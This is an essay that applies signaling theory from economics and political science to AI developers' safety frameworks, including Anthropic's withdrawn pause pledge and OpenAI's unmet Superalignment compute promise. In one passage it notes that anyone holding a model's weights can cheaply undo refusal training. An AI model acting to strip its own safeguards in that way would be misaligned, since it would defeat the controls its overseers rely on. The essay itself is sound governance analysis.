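# Costly Signals in Frontier AI Developers' Safety Commitments

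## How a cost can make a promise believable

In economics, a costly signal is an action whose cost makes it less attractive to a sender who lacks the quality being signaled. A long warranty is an example because it costs a maker of bad goods much more than a maker of sound ones. The idea is relevant to artificial intelligence because frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day, have made many safety promises that nobody can force them to keep. Some of them also give up money, time or customers in the name of safety. Whether outsiders should treat those sacrifices as a reason to believe the promises depends on the developers' incentives, and economists developed most of the tools for analyzing such questions long before AI companies existed.

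### What developers promise

Most of the promises appear in safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on which model capabilities are dangerous and what the developer will do when a model reaches them. A framework may say that the company will withhold a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until adequate safeguards are in place. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such policies, four more joined later, and twelve had published one by December 2025. All twelve policies describe safeguards for released models and some form of accountability, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development.

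Suppose there are two types of developer: a careful one that would keep its safety promises under pressure, such as when a rival is about to release first and investors are asking about the delay, and a careless one that would not. Outsiders cannot tell which type a developer is from its published safety framework, because a careless developer can publish the same framework word for word. This is a simplification, since real companies employ both sorts of people, and a new chief executive or a bad year can turn one type into the other.

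The wording of the frameworks makes imitation even easier. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, for Anthropic, was 34%. They concede that this is a severe standard for a young field, and the scores measure documents, not conduct. They also found that most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" in their policies on big steps such as pausing development. Outsiders therefore struggle to tell afterwards whether a company kept its word, so a careless developer has little to fear from signing such a promise.

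Developers can also rewrite their promises. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, the first from September 2023. A revision may be a sensible response to new knowledge or a retreat, and Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot easily tell which when a company neither lists the changes nor explains them. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that the largest companies had weakened key commitments even as their models grew more powerful, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

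This doubt is itself harmful. Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, argues that proof that a company is taking precautions would also benefit its competitors, because they could then stop cutting corners to keep up. Without such proof, a careful developer gets no credit for its care, and its rivals have reason to assume it is cutting corners.

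### When words are enough

Economists call a statement cheap talk when it costs the speaker nothing, whether or not the speaker means it. Cheap talk can still be informative. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) imagine a company, Rayco, with a demanding job and an undemanding one to fill, and an applicant, Sally, who alone knows how able she is. Suppose Sally would enjoy the demanding job if she is able and be miserable in it if she is not. She then tells Rayco the truth, and Rayco can believe her, because a lie would land her in the wrong job. But if the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability, she will say her ability is high in either case, and Rayco learns nothing.

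A frontier developer talking about its own carefulness is mostly in the position of the Sally who wants the better-paid job whatever her ability. It would like regulators, customers and recruits to think it is careful, whether or not it is. I say "mostly" because Farrell and Rabin also describe a middle case.

A speaker who wants to exaggerate only a little can still convey some information through vague statements, and people lie less than the theory predicts. So a safety framework may well be informative where a company has no motive to mislead, for example about which risks it tests for. But companies that would keep their word when it hurts them and companies that wouldn't both have every reason to say they would. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, similarly concludes that AI companies' ethical declarations signal good intent only if the companies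 that make them are reliably the ones that behave well.

Frameworks do carry some cost, though. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts public commitments among costly signals because a sender who backs down may suffer political, reputational or financial losses. The size of the expected loss depends on the chance that somebody can establish the breach. That chance is low for a vaguely worded promise, which leaves most frameworks close to cheap talk.

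### Spence's applicants

To show that it is careful, a developer needs to do something a careless one would not copy. *Job Market Signaling*, by the economist Michael Spence (1973), shows how job applicants can solve the same problem. In its model, an employer cannot see how productive an applicant will be but can see how much education the applicant has. Applicants in Group I are worth 1 to the employer and applicants in Group II are worth 2. Education teaches them nothing useful, but it is easier for the more productive group. Counting time and effort as well as money, y units of education cost a member of Group I y and a member of Group II y/2.

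Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. Everyone then gets either no education or exactly y* units, because extra units wouldn't raise their pay. A member of Group I who gets the education ends up with 2 − y*, which is less than the 1 they would get without it if y* is above 1. A member of Group II ends up with 2 − y*/2, which is more than 1 if y* is below 2. So if y* is between 1 and 2, only Group II gets the education, and the employer's belief that education identifies the productive workers turns out to be true.

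The requirement works even if the education is useless, and raising it from 1.1 to 1.9 increases Group II's costs without sorting the applicants any better. The model does need education to cost the two groups different amounts. If it cost both groups y, any requirement low enough to attract Group II would attract Group I as well. Even a difference in cost may not be enough. Spence gives the example of education that comes only in lumps of one or three units, where one unit is too little to separate the groups and three are more than Group II will take on.

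The same model can also produce a worse outcome, in which the employer learns nothing from the certificates. The employer may take a lack of education as proof of low productivity without taking education as proof of high productivity. If the requirement is low enough, everybody then studies to avoid being marked down. Game theorists call this a pooling equilibrium. In a separating equilibrium, the types behave differently, so the employer can tell them apart.

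### The same arithmetic for developers

Suppose the applicants are now developers, and being believed is worth 4 to either type, in customers, recruits and easier dealings with regulators. A developer gains that 4 by taking a safety measure that outsiders accept as proof of care, so it takes the measure if the cost is less than 4.

| Cost to careful developer | Cost to careless developer | Careful developer's net gain | Careless developer's net gain | Who takes the measure |
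|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 2 | −2 | Only the careful |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Both |
| 5 | 5 | −1 | −1 | Neither |

Outsiders can tell the two types apart only by the measure with unequal costs. The measure that costs both types 5 is more expensive for the careful developer than that one, but it is useless as a signal because neither type adopts it.

The measure that costs both types 2 has a further twist. Once outsiders notice that everybody takes it, they stop accepting it as proof, and it no longer earns the full 4. If credit rises in proportion to belief and the odds are even, it earns 2, which just covers the bill. Were the measure slightly cheaper, both types would go on paying for it indefinitely, because the company that stopped would look careless. An industry can end up with a safety ritual of this sort, one that costs every company something and distinguishes none of them. (The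 ritual may still make the models safer, which is a separate matter from what it reveals about the company.)

Competition can spoil a signal that used to work. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that rivals can undercut safety spending, and Rosenstock warns that expensive signals might be incompatible with competitive success. If a price war raises the careful developer's cost of signaling from 2 to 5 while being believed is still worth 4, the careful developer stops signaling too. Outsiders who see it stop cannot conclude that it was careless all along.

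A safety measure can have a net cost of 2 for one company and 6 for another, even if both spend the same amount on it. Suppose it takes 6 out of either company's budget. A careful developer values the resulting safety at 4, so its net cost is 2, while a careless developer places no value on that safety and bears the full 6. A penalty owed only if a company breaks its promise can also distinguish the two types of developer, because a company that expects to break its promise expects to pay.

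The amount a company spends is therefore poor evidence by itself of how much it cares about safety. A sum that would force a struggling company to cancel a product may be negligible to a rich one. If the rich companies pay and the poor ones do not, the spending separates companies by wealth, and outsiders learn about care only to the extent that care and wealth go together. Spence notes more generally in a footnote that the cost of a signal may fall with one kind of ability and not with another, so the same signal can be informative about the first but not the second.

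### When the gains differ

A signal can still separate careful developers from careless ones when it costs both the same, provided they gain different amounts from sending it. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, states the usual requirement, the single-crossing condition, in terms of the sender's whole payoff. Roughly, if the careless developer likes a bigger signal with a better response at least as much as a smaller signal with a worse one, the careful developer must strictly prefer the bigger signal with the better response. That preference can come from either a lower cost or a larger benefit.

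The measure that costs both types 5 can separate them if being believed is now worth 7 to the careful developer and still only 4 to the careless one. The careful developer may gain more because it expects to keep its promises and the customers they attract, while the careless one expects to lose those customers at the first scandal. The careful developer then nets 2 by adopting the measure and the careless one loses 1, so only the careful developer has reason to adopt it.

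But a careless developer may gain more from being trusted than a careful one would, most obviously where regulation is at stake. In 2023, fifteen leading AI companies signed voluntary commitments at the White House.

Seven companies signed the White House commitments in July and eight more in September. Under the terms, as described in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), the companies intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. Promises that look solid could plausibly make binding rules seem less urgent. If so, they most benefit the company that the rules would have forced to change the most.

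Suppose trust is worth 4 to the careful developer and 7 to the careless one. The measure that costs the careful developer 2 and the careless one 6 no longer separates them, because the careful developer nets 2, the careless one nets 1, and both adopt it. If a measure costs each of them 5, the careless developer nets 2 and the careful one loses 1, so only the careless one would adopt it. Outsiders who understood this would give no credit for the measure, and then the careless developer would have no reason to adopt it either.

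A measure separates careful developers from careless ones when its total gain exceeds its cost for the careful developer but falls short of its cost for the careless one. The total includes gains that don't depend on being believed, such as sales to customers who want a safer product. Spence treats education this way, adding any other returns to the wage, and warns that if education is too productive relative to its cost, everyone will invest heavily in it and it may stop being a signal.

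### How far belief should move

Few real measures will sort companies perfectly. Costs vary within each type: some careful developers cannot afford a measure, and some careless ones take it because a big customer insisted. The question for an outsider is then how much more confident to be after seeing a developer take the measure, and Bayes' rule gives the answer. Let p be the outsider's initial probability that the developer is careful, a the share of careful developers that take the measure, and b the share of careless developers that take it. Then

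probability that a developer which took the measure is careful = (p × a) / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

If there are 100 careful developers and 100 careless ones, an observer should start out thinking that any given developer has a 50% chance of being careful. If 80% of the careful developers and 20% of the careless ones take a measure, 80 of the 100 developers that take it are careful, so seeing a developer take it should raise the observer's estimate to 80%. If the careful developers do the same but 60% of the careless ones take it, 80 of 140 are careful, and the estimate should rise only to about 57%. The difference comes entirely from how many careless developers take the measure.

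The rule also applies to refusals. With shares of 80% and 20%, an outsider's confidence in a developer that declines the measure falls from 50% to 20%. With shares of 80% and 60%, it falls only to about 33%. If the outsider starts out sceptical, at 20%, seeing a developer take the measure raises their confidence to 50% in the first case and 25% in the second.

Weak measures add up, but slowly. Five measures at 80% and 60% move belief about as far as one at 80% and 20%, if the five are independent. If a single decision to court regulators lay behind them all, outsiders would learn almost nothing from the fifth that they had not learned from the first.

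Nobody has figures for a and b. Spence's employer hires repeatedly, sees how applicants turn out and corrects mistaken beliefs. People watching frontier developers have only a handful of companies to learn from, and few occasions when keeping a promise clearly hurt the company. Waiting for more experience is also worse here than in hiring because, as Stelling and colleagues note, some of the possible harms could be irreversible. The percentages in the example therefore represent judgements about motive, and two people can reasonably disagree about them.

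For any particular measure, those judgements depend on three questions. The first is how much the measure cost the developer, net of everything it gained. The second is whether outsiders can see that cost. Making it visible is difficult because, as Brundage points out, the information needed to show that a developer is harmless may compromise security, privacy or intellectual property. The third, on which the 80% and the 57% depend, is whether a careless developer would have accepted the same cost.

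## Costs paid now and costs paid only on breach

Whether a careless developer would accept a cost depends a good deal on when it has to pay. A developer that gives $10 million to safety research loses the money that day, while one that agrees to forfeit $10 million if it ever releases an untested model may never lose anything. Political scientists worked out this distinction while studying governments that threaten war, because those governments have the same trouble getting others to believe them.

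### Sinking costs and tying hands

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) described two ways for a leader to show that a threat or commitment is serious. The leader can sink costs by doing something expensive immediately, such as mobilizing troops, or tie hands by making a public commitment that voters at home will punish the leader for breaking. Fearon calls that punishment an audience cost, and the leader suffers it only after failing to follow through.

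Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, gives a worked example. A challenger can leave things as they are, which is worth 0, or threaten a defender. If it makes a threat, it gets 10 if the defender gives way and −10 if it then backs down itself. War against a weak defender is worth −1 to a tough challenger and −12 to a weak one. A weak challenger would therefore rather back down than fight, and the defender would like to know which kind of challenger it faces.

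Suppose that making a threat requires mobilization, which costs a tough challenger 5 and a weak one 11. A weak challenger now loses by making the threat even if the defender gives way at once, because 10 − 11 is −1. Only tough challengers mobilize, and the defender gives way to them. But mobilizing doesn't make a weak challenger more willing to fight, because the 11 is subtracted whether it fights or backs down. If it mobilized anyway and met resistance, it would get −21 by backing down and −23 by fighting, so it would still back down.

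An audience cost lowers only the payoff from backing down after a public promise. If it lowers that payoff by 6 for the weak challenger, from −10 to −16, the challenger now prefers to fight, which gives it −12. Its threat has become credible even though its payoff from fighting has not changed.

In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs. Part of the reason is that a leader who follows through never incurs the audience cost but would still bear a sunk cost. The advantage holds even though tying hands creates a greater risk of war.

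Real cases are less clear-cut, and Fearon was puzzled that some leaders do seem to bluff. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, notes that mobilizing troops both sinks costs and ties hands, since the army costs money whether or not war follows and improves the chance of winning if it does. In a model that includes both effects, bluffing becomes possible again.

### Revealing a motive and changing an incentive

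The same distinction applies to a developer that has promised not to release a model until certain safeguards are ready. Suppose that keeping the promise later costs 8 in lost sales. A careful developer keeps the promise because it values the resulting safety at 9, while a careless developer places no value on that safety and releases the model.

Now suppose both developers had given 3 to safety research a year earlier. They can't get that money back, whatever they do next. The careless developer still loses 8 by waiting and nothing by releasing, so it releases. Outsiders may have learned something about its motives from the donation, but the donation could not make a careless developer behave any better.

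If breaking the promise carried a penalty of 10, the careless developer would lose 8 by waiting and 10 by releasing, so it would wait. Outsiders would no longer need to know which type of developer it was. The careful developer would never incur the penalty.

The penalty may also stop a careless developer from making the promise. If being believed is worth 4 and the awkward moment is certain to come, promising gains it 4 and costs it 8. If the chance of that moment is only one in four, the expected cost falls to 2 and the careless developer will sign, but it will also keep its word. This assumes that outsiders notice every breach. If they notice only half, the expected penalty is 5, and the careless developer breaks its word by releasing the model.

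*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as a course of action that an actor cannot abandon, or can abandon only at significant cost to itself. This definition excludes donations, as well as promises that the developer can break without anyone finding out.

Evidence about motives also goes out of date. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States government could convince rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One obstacle, which they call the type shift problem, is that officials leave and those who stay can change their minds. Companies have the same problem when a founder departs or new investors gain influence. A donation made under the old management is weak evidence about the new management's motives, but a penalty for breaking a commitment still gives the new management a reason to keep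 it if they would have to pay.

Patell and Guest describe another way a penalty can weaken, the power shift problem, in which a cost that looks large today becomes small beside what the sender could gain later. They note that if AI produced enormous economic growth, sums that are very large by today's standards might seem trivial. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation already looks small for the largest developers, and it does not grow with a company's revenue.

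Patell and Guest are especially doubtful that sunk costs can reassure rivals. An aggressive state gains more than a restrained one from persuading its rivals not to attack early, so it would incur the same sunk cost, wait until it was strong enough and then do as it liked. A careless developer that hopes to stave off regulation is in a similar position. The analogy is loose, since a regulator can still act against a company later, but a defeated state cannot act against its conqueror.

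### Costs paid in instalments and costs earned back

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, argues that Fearon's two kinds of cost cover only half the possibilities. A cost can fall now or later, and it may or may not depend on what the sender does later. Fearon's sunk costs fall now regardless of the sender's later conduct, while his tied-hands costs fall later and depend on that conduct.

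The sender pays an instalment cost later, whatever it does. Quek's example is a nuclear base that the United States builds abroad to show that it will defend the host country. Construction is a sunk cost, and maintenance is an instalment cost. Quek estimates that maintaining one such base costs about $260 million a year, compared with a total of $384 million for building the weapons facilities at existing airbases. An AI developer's safety team also has instalment costs, because it needs salaries and computing power every year.

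A sender may stop paying instalment costs. Quek distinguishes costs that the sender cannot escape, for instance because dismantling a base would cost more than running it, from costs that the sender can escape. Observers will discount escapable costs unless something penalizes the sender for stopping, so an instalment cost may need to be backed by a tied-hands cost, which the sender pays only if it stops. Most spending on safety teams is escapable, as developers have shown by dissolving some of those teams.

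The sender pays a reducible cost up front but can earn it back by doing what it said it would. Someone who packs a suitcase before threatening to move out has already done part of the work of moving. Quek also gives the example of bomb shelters, which cost a government money up front but would make a war less costly to fight.

A developer could do something similar by building the safeguards for its next, more dangerous model before it has trained that model. In the earlier example, keeping the promise cost 8 because the developer lost sales while it waited for the safeguards. If building them early cuts the delay so that the loss is only 3, a careless developer still does better by breaking its word when there is no penalty. But an expected penalty of 5, which was too small to hold it before, is now enough. Early preparation can make a promise believable even where outsiders would miss half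 of all breaches. (In Quek's survey experiments, reducible costs were also the only kind that made a threat more believable even when they were low.)

In its 2023 brief *Decoding Intentions*, CSET applied Quek's four kinds to AI. Its examples cover governments as well as companies:

| Kind of cost | When it falls | Does it depend on later conduct? | CSET's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | Licensing and registration requirements; large investments in testing facilities |
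| Tied hands | Later | Yes | Public commitments to test and evaluate models |
| Instalment | Later | No | Sustained verification of AI systems; accounting for the chips in data centres |
| Reducible | Now | Yes | More interpretable models; work on AI standards |

Some of these costs fit their categories better than others. An interpretable model, one whose workings people can understand, may be easier to repair and sell. A developer would get those benefits whether or not it kept its safety promises. Investing in interpretability is therefore partly an ordinary business expense, and earning the money back is weak evidence that the developer will keep its promises.

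The brief generally defines a costly signal as something that makes the sender worse off if it backs down. This definition fits tied hands but not sunk costs, because a sunk cost such as a testing facility costs the same whether its owner later behaves well or badly.

A cost's classification can also change over time. In a case study of language models, the brief treats Anthropic's decision to hold back its first chatbot, Claude, as an instalment cost, because the company was giving up future revenue. Once the delay ended, the lost revenue was a sunk cost. Quek makes the same distinction between announcing a base, which only indicates a future expense, and building it. A developer's announcement that it will spend a large sum on safety over five years deserves less credit in the first week than in the fifth year.

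### Taking the option away

The strongest way to tie one's hands is to remove the choice. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. In the case they discuss, the United States would make it difficult or impossible for itself to use AI to threaten another country's survival. It might build AI systems that lack the necessary capabilities, or that refuse to use them even when their operator asks. If rivals could be sure of such a guarantee, American intentions would no longer matter to them.

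Patell and Guest acknowledge that this is far off. Developers can't yet make AI systems refuse reliably. Outsiders would have to check the systems they know about and also whether others are hidden from them. An AI system without dangerous capabilities might still help invent a dangerous technology or build a successor without the same limits.

A developer that wanted to bind itself in this way would face another obstacle. Patell and Guest note in a footnote that anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo some of the usual training that makes it refuse requests. This training can restrain customers, but the developer holds the weights and could reverse it the day after outsiders inspected the model. Controls built into the chips might be harder to reverse, although Patell and Guest cite an estimate that one such technology could take several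 years to develop.

Escrow is a less drastic option. Patell and Guest suggest that a government could deposit assets that it would get back if it kept its commitment and lose if it broke it. A developer could do the same with money. The deposit would have to exceed what the developer stood to gain from a breach, and someone outside the company would have to decide whether a breach had occurred.

There are good reasons to refuse such an arrangement. In *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, Reiter (2025) disputes the common view that governments tied their hands throughout the Cold War, arguing that they preferred flexible commitments because binding ones could draw them into the wrong war. A binding commitment could similarly force a developer to pause unnecessarily. Its tests might raise a false alarm, for example, and it might lose customers to a rival with worse safeguards while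 it waited. Binding commitments can also prevent an actor from correcting a mistake, as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns about AI systems that make commitments for people.

A careful developer might therefore decline to bind itself for good reasons, so outsiders shouldn't treat the refusal as proof of carelessness. But outsiders must then rely on the developer's motives, which they can't see.

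### What each clause of a framework costs

Safety frameworks contain very different kinds of promises. The entries in this table are rough judgements about a typical developer, assuming no contract or specific law adds a penalty.

| Clause | Cost at signing | Cost later | Loss on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a policy | Staff time for drafting | Staff time for updates | Some embarrassment |
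| Run evaluations | Designing the first tests | Staff, computing power and time for each new model | Reputation, if anyone learns of the missing tests |
| Fund a safety team | Recruitment | Salaries and computing power every year | Reputation; possible resignations and public criticism by staff |
| Admit outside testers | Agreeing terms and setting up secure access | Staff time, possible delays and the risk of an unwelcome finding | Reputation; the testers can announce that they lost access |
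| Pause if safeguards fall short | Almost nothing | Nothing until the condition is met, then lost sales and lost ground to rivals | Reputation; possible departures of staff and customers |

Evaluations, safety teams and outside testers are mainly instalment costs, which a developer can stop paying, but the three differ in how soon outsiders would notice. Outside testers know at once when a developer shuts them out, while outsiders may never notice that it has quietly shortened its internal evaluations.

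The pause clause works differently from the rest. It is what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls an if-then commitment, under which a developer takes a specified step once a model reaches a specified level of capability. A developer gives up little by signing one, because the condition may seem remote. Keeping it may demand more of the developer than anything else in the framework, and a careless developer will keep it only if breaking it would bring a still larger loss. In most cases, that loss is only damage to the developer's reputation.

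A developer can also escape the cost by changing its policy, an option the table leaves out. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, developers don't have to justify their safety decisions before any forum. A developer that foresees a costly obligation can delete the clause before the obligation arises, and so break no promise. Even under California's law, it presumably owes no fine for ignoring a clause it has already deleted. Unless withdrawing a commitment is also costly, even a heavy penalty for breach won't bind a developer for long.

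### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, came to be seen as a pledge to pause development if adequate safeguards were not in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

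The pledge cost Anthropic very little when it was made. Anthropic paid no deposit and gave no outsider the power to enforce the promise. It took on a chance of a large cost later. That chance may have looked small or distant in 2023, but it grew as models improved. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings or that they could not rule out that the models had crossed a capability threshold. Crossing a threshold doesn't require a pause if the safeguards are ready, but it does mean that the promise applies in practice.

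According to Semafor's headline, the company wanted to avoid slower development. The condition about competitors suggests it reasoned that if several companies are level and one stops, the others will carry on, and the most capable models will then come from companies that were less willing to stop. A careful developer could sincerely believe this, and might also think it more honest to withdraw a promise in advance than to break it when the time came.

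The obvious reply is that outsiders needed the pledge most when competitors were close. A developer with a long lead can pause without losing its position, so a promise to pause in that situation is easy to keep. Competition was also foreseeable in 2023. Under the new condition, somebody must also judge whether a lead is significant. If the company does this itself, outsiders will find its judgement hard to dispute. Critics have separately accused Anthropic's leadership of quietly walking back other safety commitments, and to them the change looks like part of a pattern.

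The cost of the withdrawal is harder to estimate. It brought unfavourable headlines and probably made some people trust Anthropic's remaining promises less. The company had no deposit at stake, and nobody has quantified the damage to its reputation. But the decision suggests an upper limit, since Anthropic presumably expected to lose less by dropping the pledge than by keeping it. If so, the pledge had stopped binding the company before the company ever had to pause under it. The withdrawal may also harm everyone else indirectly, since *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that when one developer weakens its standards, market incentives push the others to follow.

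The change is only modest evidence that Anthropic is careless, because many careful developers might have done the same. Suppose that 60% of careful developers and 90% of careless ones would drop such a pledge under similar pressure. An outsider who had thought Anthropic equally likely to be careful or careless should then lower the probability that it is careful from 50% to 40%. Someone who thinks hardly any careful developer would have dropped the pledge should lower it much further. The change is much stronger evidence about the pledge, because it showed that the company could remove it when it became inconvenient.

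A few additions would have made it harder to remove. The policy could have required a year's notice before any weakening took effect, so that Anthropic could not escape an obligation it saw coming. It could also have given an outside body a veto over changes, or put money in escrow. Each would have reduced the company's flexibility, which Reiter's governments were so reluctant to give up, and a year's notice would have been restrictive because AI develops quickly.

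Anthropic has held a model back even without the pledge. In April 2026 it announced Mythos, which it said could find thousands of unpatched security holes in major operating systems and browsers, and judged the model too dangerous for public release, according to TechTrenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. The pledge, however, had covered development rather than release. The decision is some evidence of what Anthropic was willing to give up at the time, but it does not oblige the company to hold back the next model.

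## Safety teams and reserved computing power

A safety team costs a developer money for as long as the team exists, while holding back a model costs it a few months of sales. Developers like to cite that continuing expense when they want people to trust them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic, which he runs, had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to the risks of AI. He gave no figure, and one would have been hard to interpret without knowing what it included.

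### What a safety team costs

A safety team uses salaries and computing power, and it may also take people away from capability work, which attracts customers by making models more able. Adding all of these together would count some costs twice. Suppose a researcher earns 1 unit a year and would add 3 units a year to the company's income by working on products. If the company moves her to the safety team, its payroll stays the same, so the move costs only the 3 units of lost income. If it instead hires someone at the same salary who would only ever have joined to work on safety, the cost is the 1 unit added to payroll. The transfer costs three times as much as the hire, but only the hire appears in the accounts as new spending.

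An hour of safety research on a chip costs the company what it would have earned by using that hour to train or run a product. When chips are scarce, this can be well above the price of renting the chip for that hour.

A developer that stops paying these instalment costs can reassign the people and chips, so the announced budget is a poor guide to what it has given up. A better measure is the amount spent minus whatever the developer recovers by reassigning them.

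Suppose a developer announces a safety team that will cost 20 units a year for four years, or 80 in total, but closes it after one year. The staff and chips reserved for the other three years were worth 60. The developer recovers only 55 of that, because some researchers resign and others need time to learn their new jobs. The team therefore cost 25, counting the first year's 20 and the 5 lost in closing it. Anyone who credited the developer with the full 80 credited it with more than three times what it spent.

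The announcement does very little to help outsiders tell a careful developer from a careless one, because a careful developer that keeps the team for four years pays the whole 80, while a careless one that closes it early pays only 25. The careful developer may still be better off if it values the research.

A team of researchers committed to safety binds a developer a little more than the same money spent on computing power. The developer can move chips from safety experiments to training a chatbot the next day, but researchers who came to work on safety may quit and explain why in public if they are reassigned.

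### The promise of 20%

OpenAI's Superalignment team is the best-documented example. The company announced the team on 5 July 2023 and gave it the task of working out how people could control a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system much smarter than humans. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of solving the problem within four years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, would lead the team with Jan Leike, who headed the company's work on alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend.

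OpenAI planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. This required a great many chips, so the company promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

Leike said at the time that the reserved computing power was "not a small amount" (AIwire, *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI*, 2023). He also said that most of the previous alignment team had joined the new one. Because OpenAI was already paying those people, much of the staff cost was not new, and the computing power was the larger part of what it offered to give up.

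But the promise was vague. The 20% apparently applied only to the computing power OpenAI had secured "to date", meaning by July 2023. "Secured" could mean only chips already running, or it could include chips on order, and OpenAI gave no total for either. Nor did it say how it would spread the 20% over the four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quoted a source who said that nobody had told the team whether to expect 20% each year or 5% each year. The source thought it could even have meant 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

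It was also unclear which teams would receive the computing power. OpenAI dedicated it to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and said it expected many teams to contribute. Under this wording, chips that other teams used for relevant work could count towards the 20%, and OpenAI would decide which work was relevant.

### How a fifth becomes a fiftieth

A fixed amount of computing power becomes a smaller share of a company's total as that total grows. The totals in this table are illustrative. OpenAI's total in July 2023 is set at 100, so 20% of it is 20.

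| Total computing power | Share if the effort gets 20 every year | Share if it gets 5 every year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 200 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 500 | 4% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 0.5% |

If the total doubled each year, it would be 100, 200, 400 and 800 over the four years, or 1,500 in all. An effort that got 20 every year would receive 80 of that, or about 5%, and one that got 5 every year would receive 20, or about 1.3%. If OpenAI instead allocated 2 in each of the first three years and 14 in the fourth, the fourth year's allocation would be less than 2% of that year's total.

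So OpenAI could have kept a promise that sounded like a fifth of its computing power with not much more than a hundredth of it. Promising a fixed amount can still be reasonable. A company that pledges a share of all the computing power it will ever own doesn't know how much it is committing, and 20 units can support as much research after the company has grown as before. But if the purpose is to keep safety research in step with the models it is meant to control, the share matters more, because the company's other computing power has grown from 80 units to 980.

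### What the team received

The team lasted less than a year. According to Kahn, who spoke to about half a dozen people familiar with its work, it never got close to the promised 20% of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Researchers could ask for more between quarterly budget meetings, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. The team published experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source told Kahn that the shortage had held up its more ambitious ideas.

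Office politics seems to have worsened the team's problems with computing power. In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said that the problems then grew worse, though another said that the team had faced them from the start. Sutskever had been the only team member with enough influence to argue successfully for its share, so the company's public promise had come to depend on his standing.

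Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and would give them other work in the company. A later New Yorker investigation, summarised in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, put the team's share at 1 to 2% of OpenAI's computing power.

Kahn's anonymous sources may have had grievances, and they knew more about what their own team received than about what other teams were doing. But Leike made a similar complaint under his own name, writing that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The anonymous sources also took some risk by talking, because OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back shares from former employees who criticised it. Altman said that he had not known about the provision and that OpenAI had never used it. Anonymity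 reduced the sources' risk, but people with money at stake still have less reason than most to invent a story.

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment, but Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, replied publicly to Leike. They thanked him, said that OpenAI needed to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model, and argued for closer testing of the models it was developing. Kahn took this to mean much less emphasis on theories about how to make future models safe.

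OpenAI almost certainly broke its promise if it meant 20% in each year, or even 5%, unless other teams were using a great deal of computing power on the same problem. If it meant to deliver most of the computing power in the fourth year, it had not yet broken the promise when it closed the team. That reading is implausible, since a four-year research plan can hardly wait three years for the main resource it needs. But nobody outside the company could rule it out from the published wording, so OpenAI risked very little by making the promise.

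The episode did OpenAI some harm. It lost two prominent researchers, and Kahn counted at least six other safety researchers who had left various teams in the preceding months. Headlines about the missing computing power presumably made its later promises less believable. But OpenAI kept the chips and whichever of the 25 people were willing to stay. An allocation of 1 or 2 units for ten months is very little compared with a pledge of 20 units a year for four years.

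### Did the priorities change?

In October 2024, OpenAI closed another group, AGI Readiness, which had advised the company on whether it and the rest of the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as people at most kinds of work. The group's head, Miles Brundage, announced that he was leaving and that its members would join other teams. In November 2023, according to press reports, Meta split up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to generative AI.

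Meta's treatment of its Fundamental AI Research unit is a looser parallel. NBC Los Angeles' *AI research takes a backseat to profits* reports that, according to current and former employees, Meta had sidelined the unit in favour of the group that builds generative AI products. But the unit did general research, so its decline shows how commercial pressure moves people and chips but little about Meta's view of safety.

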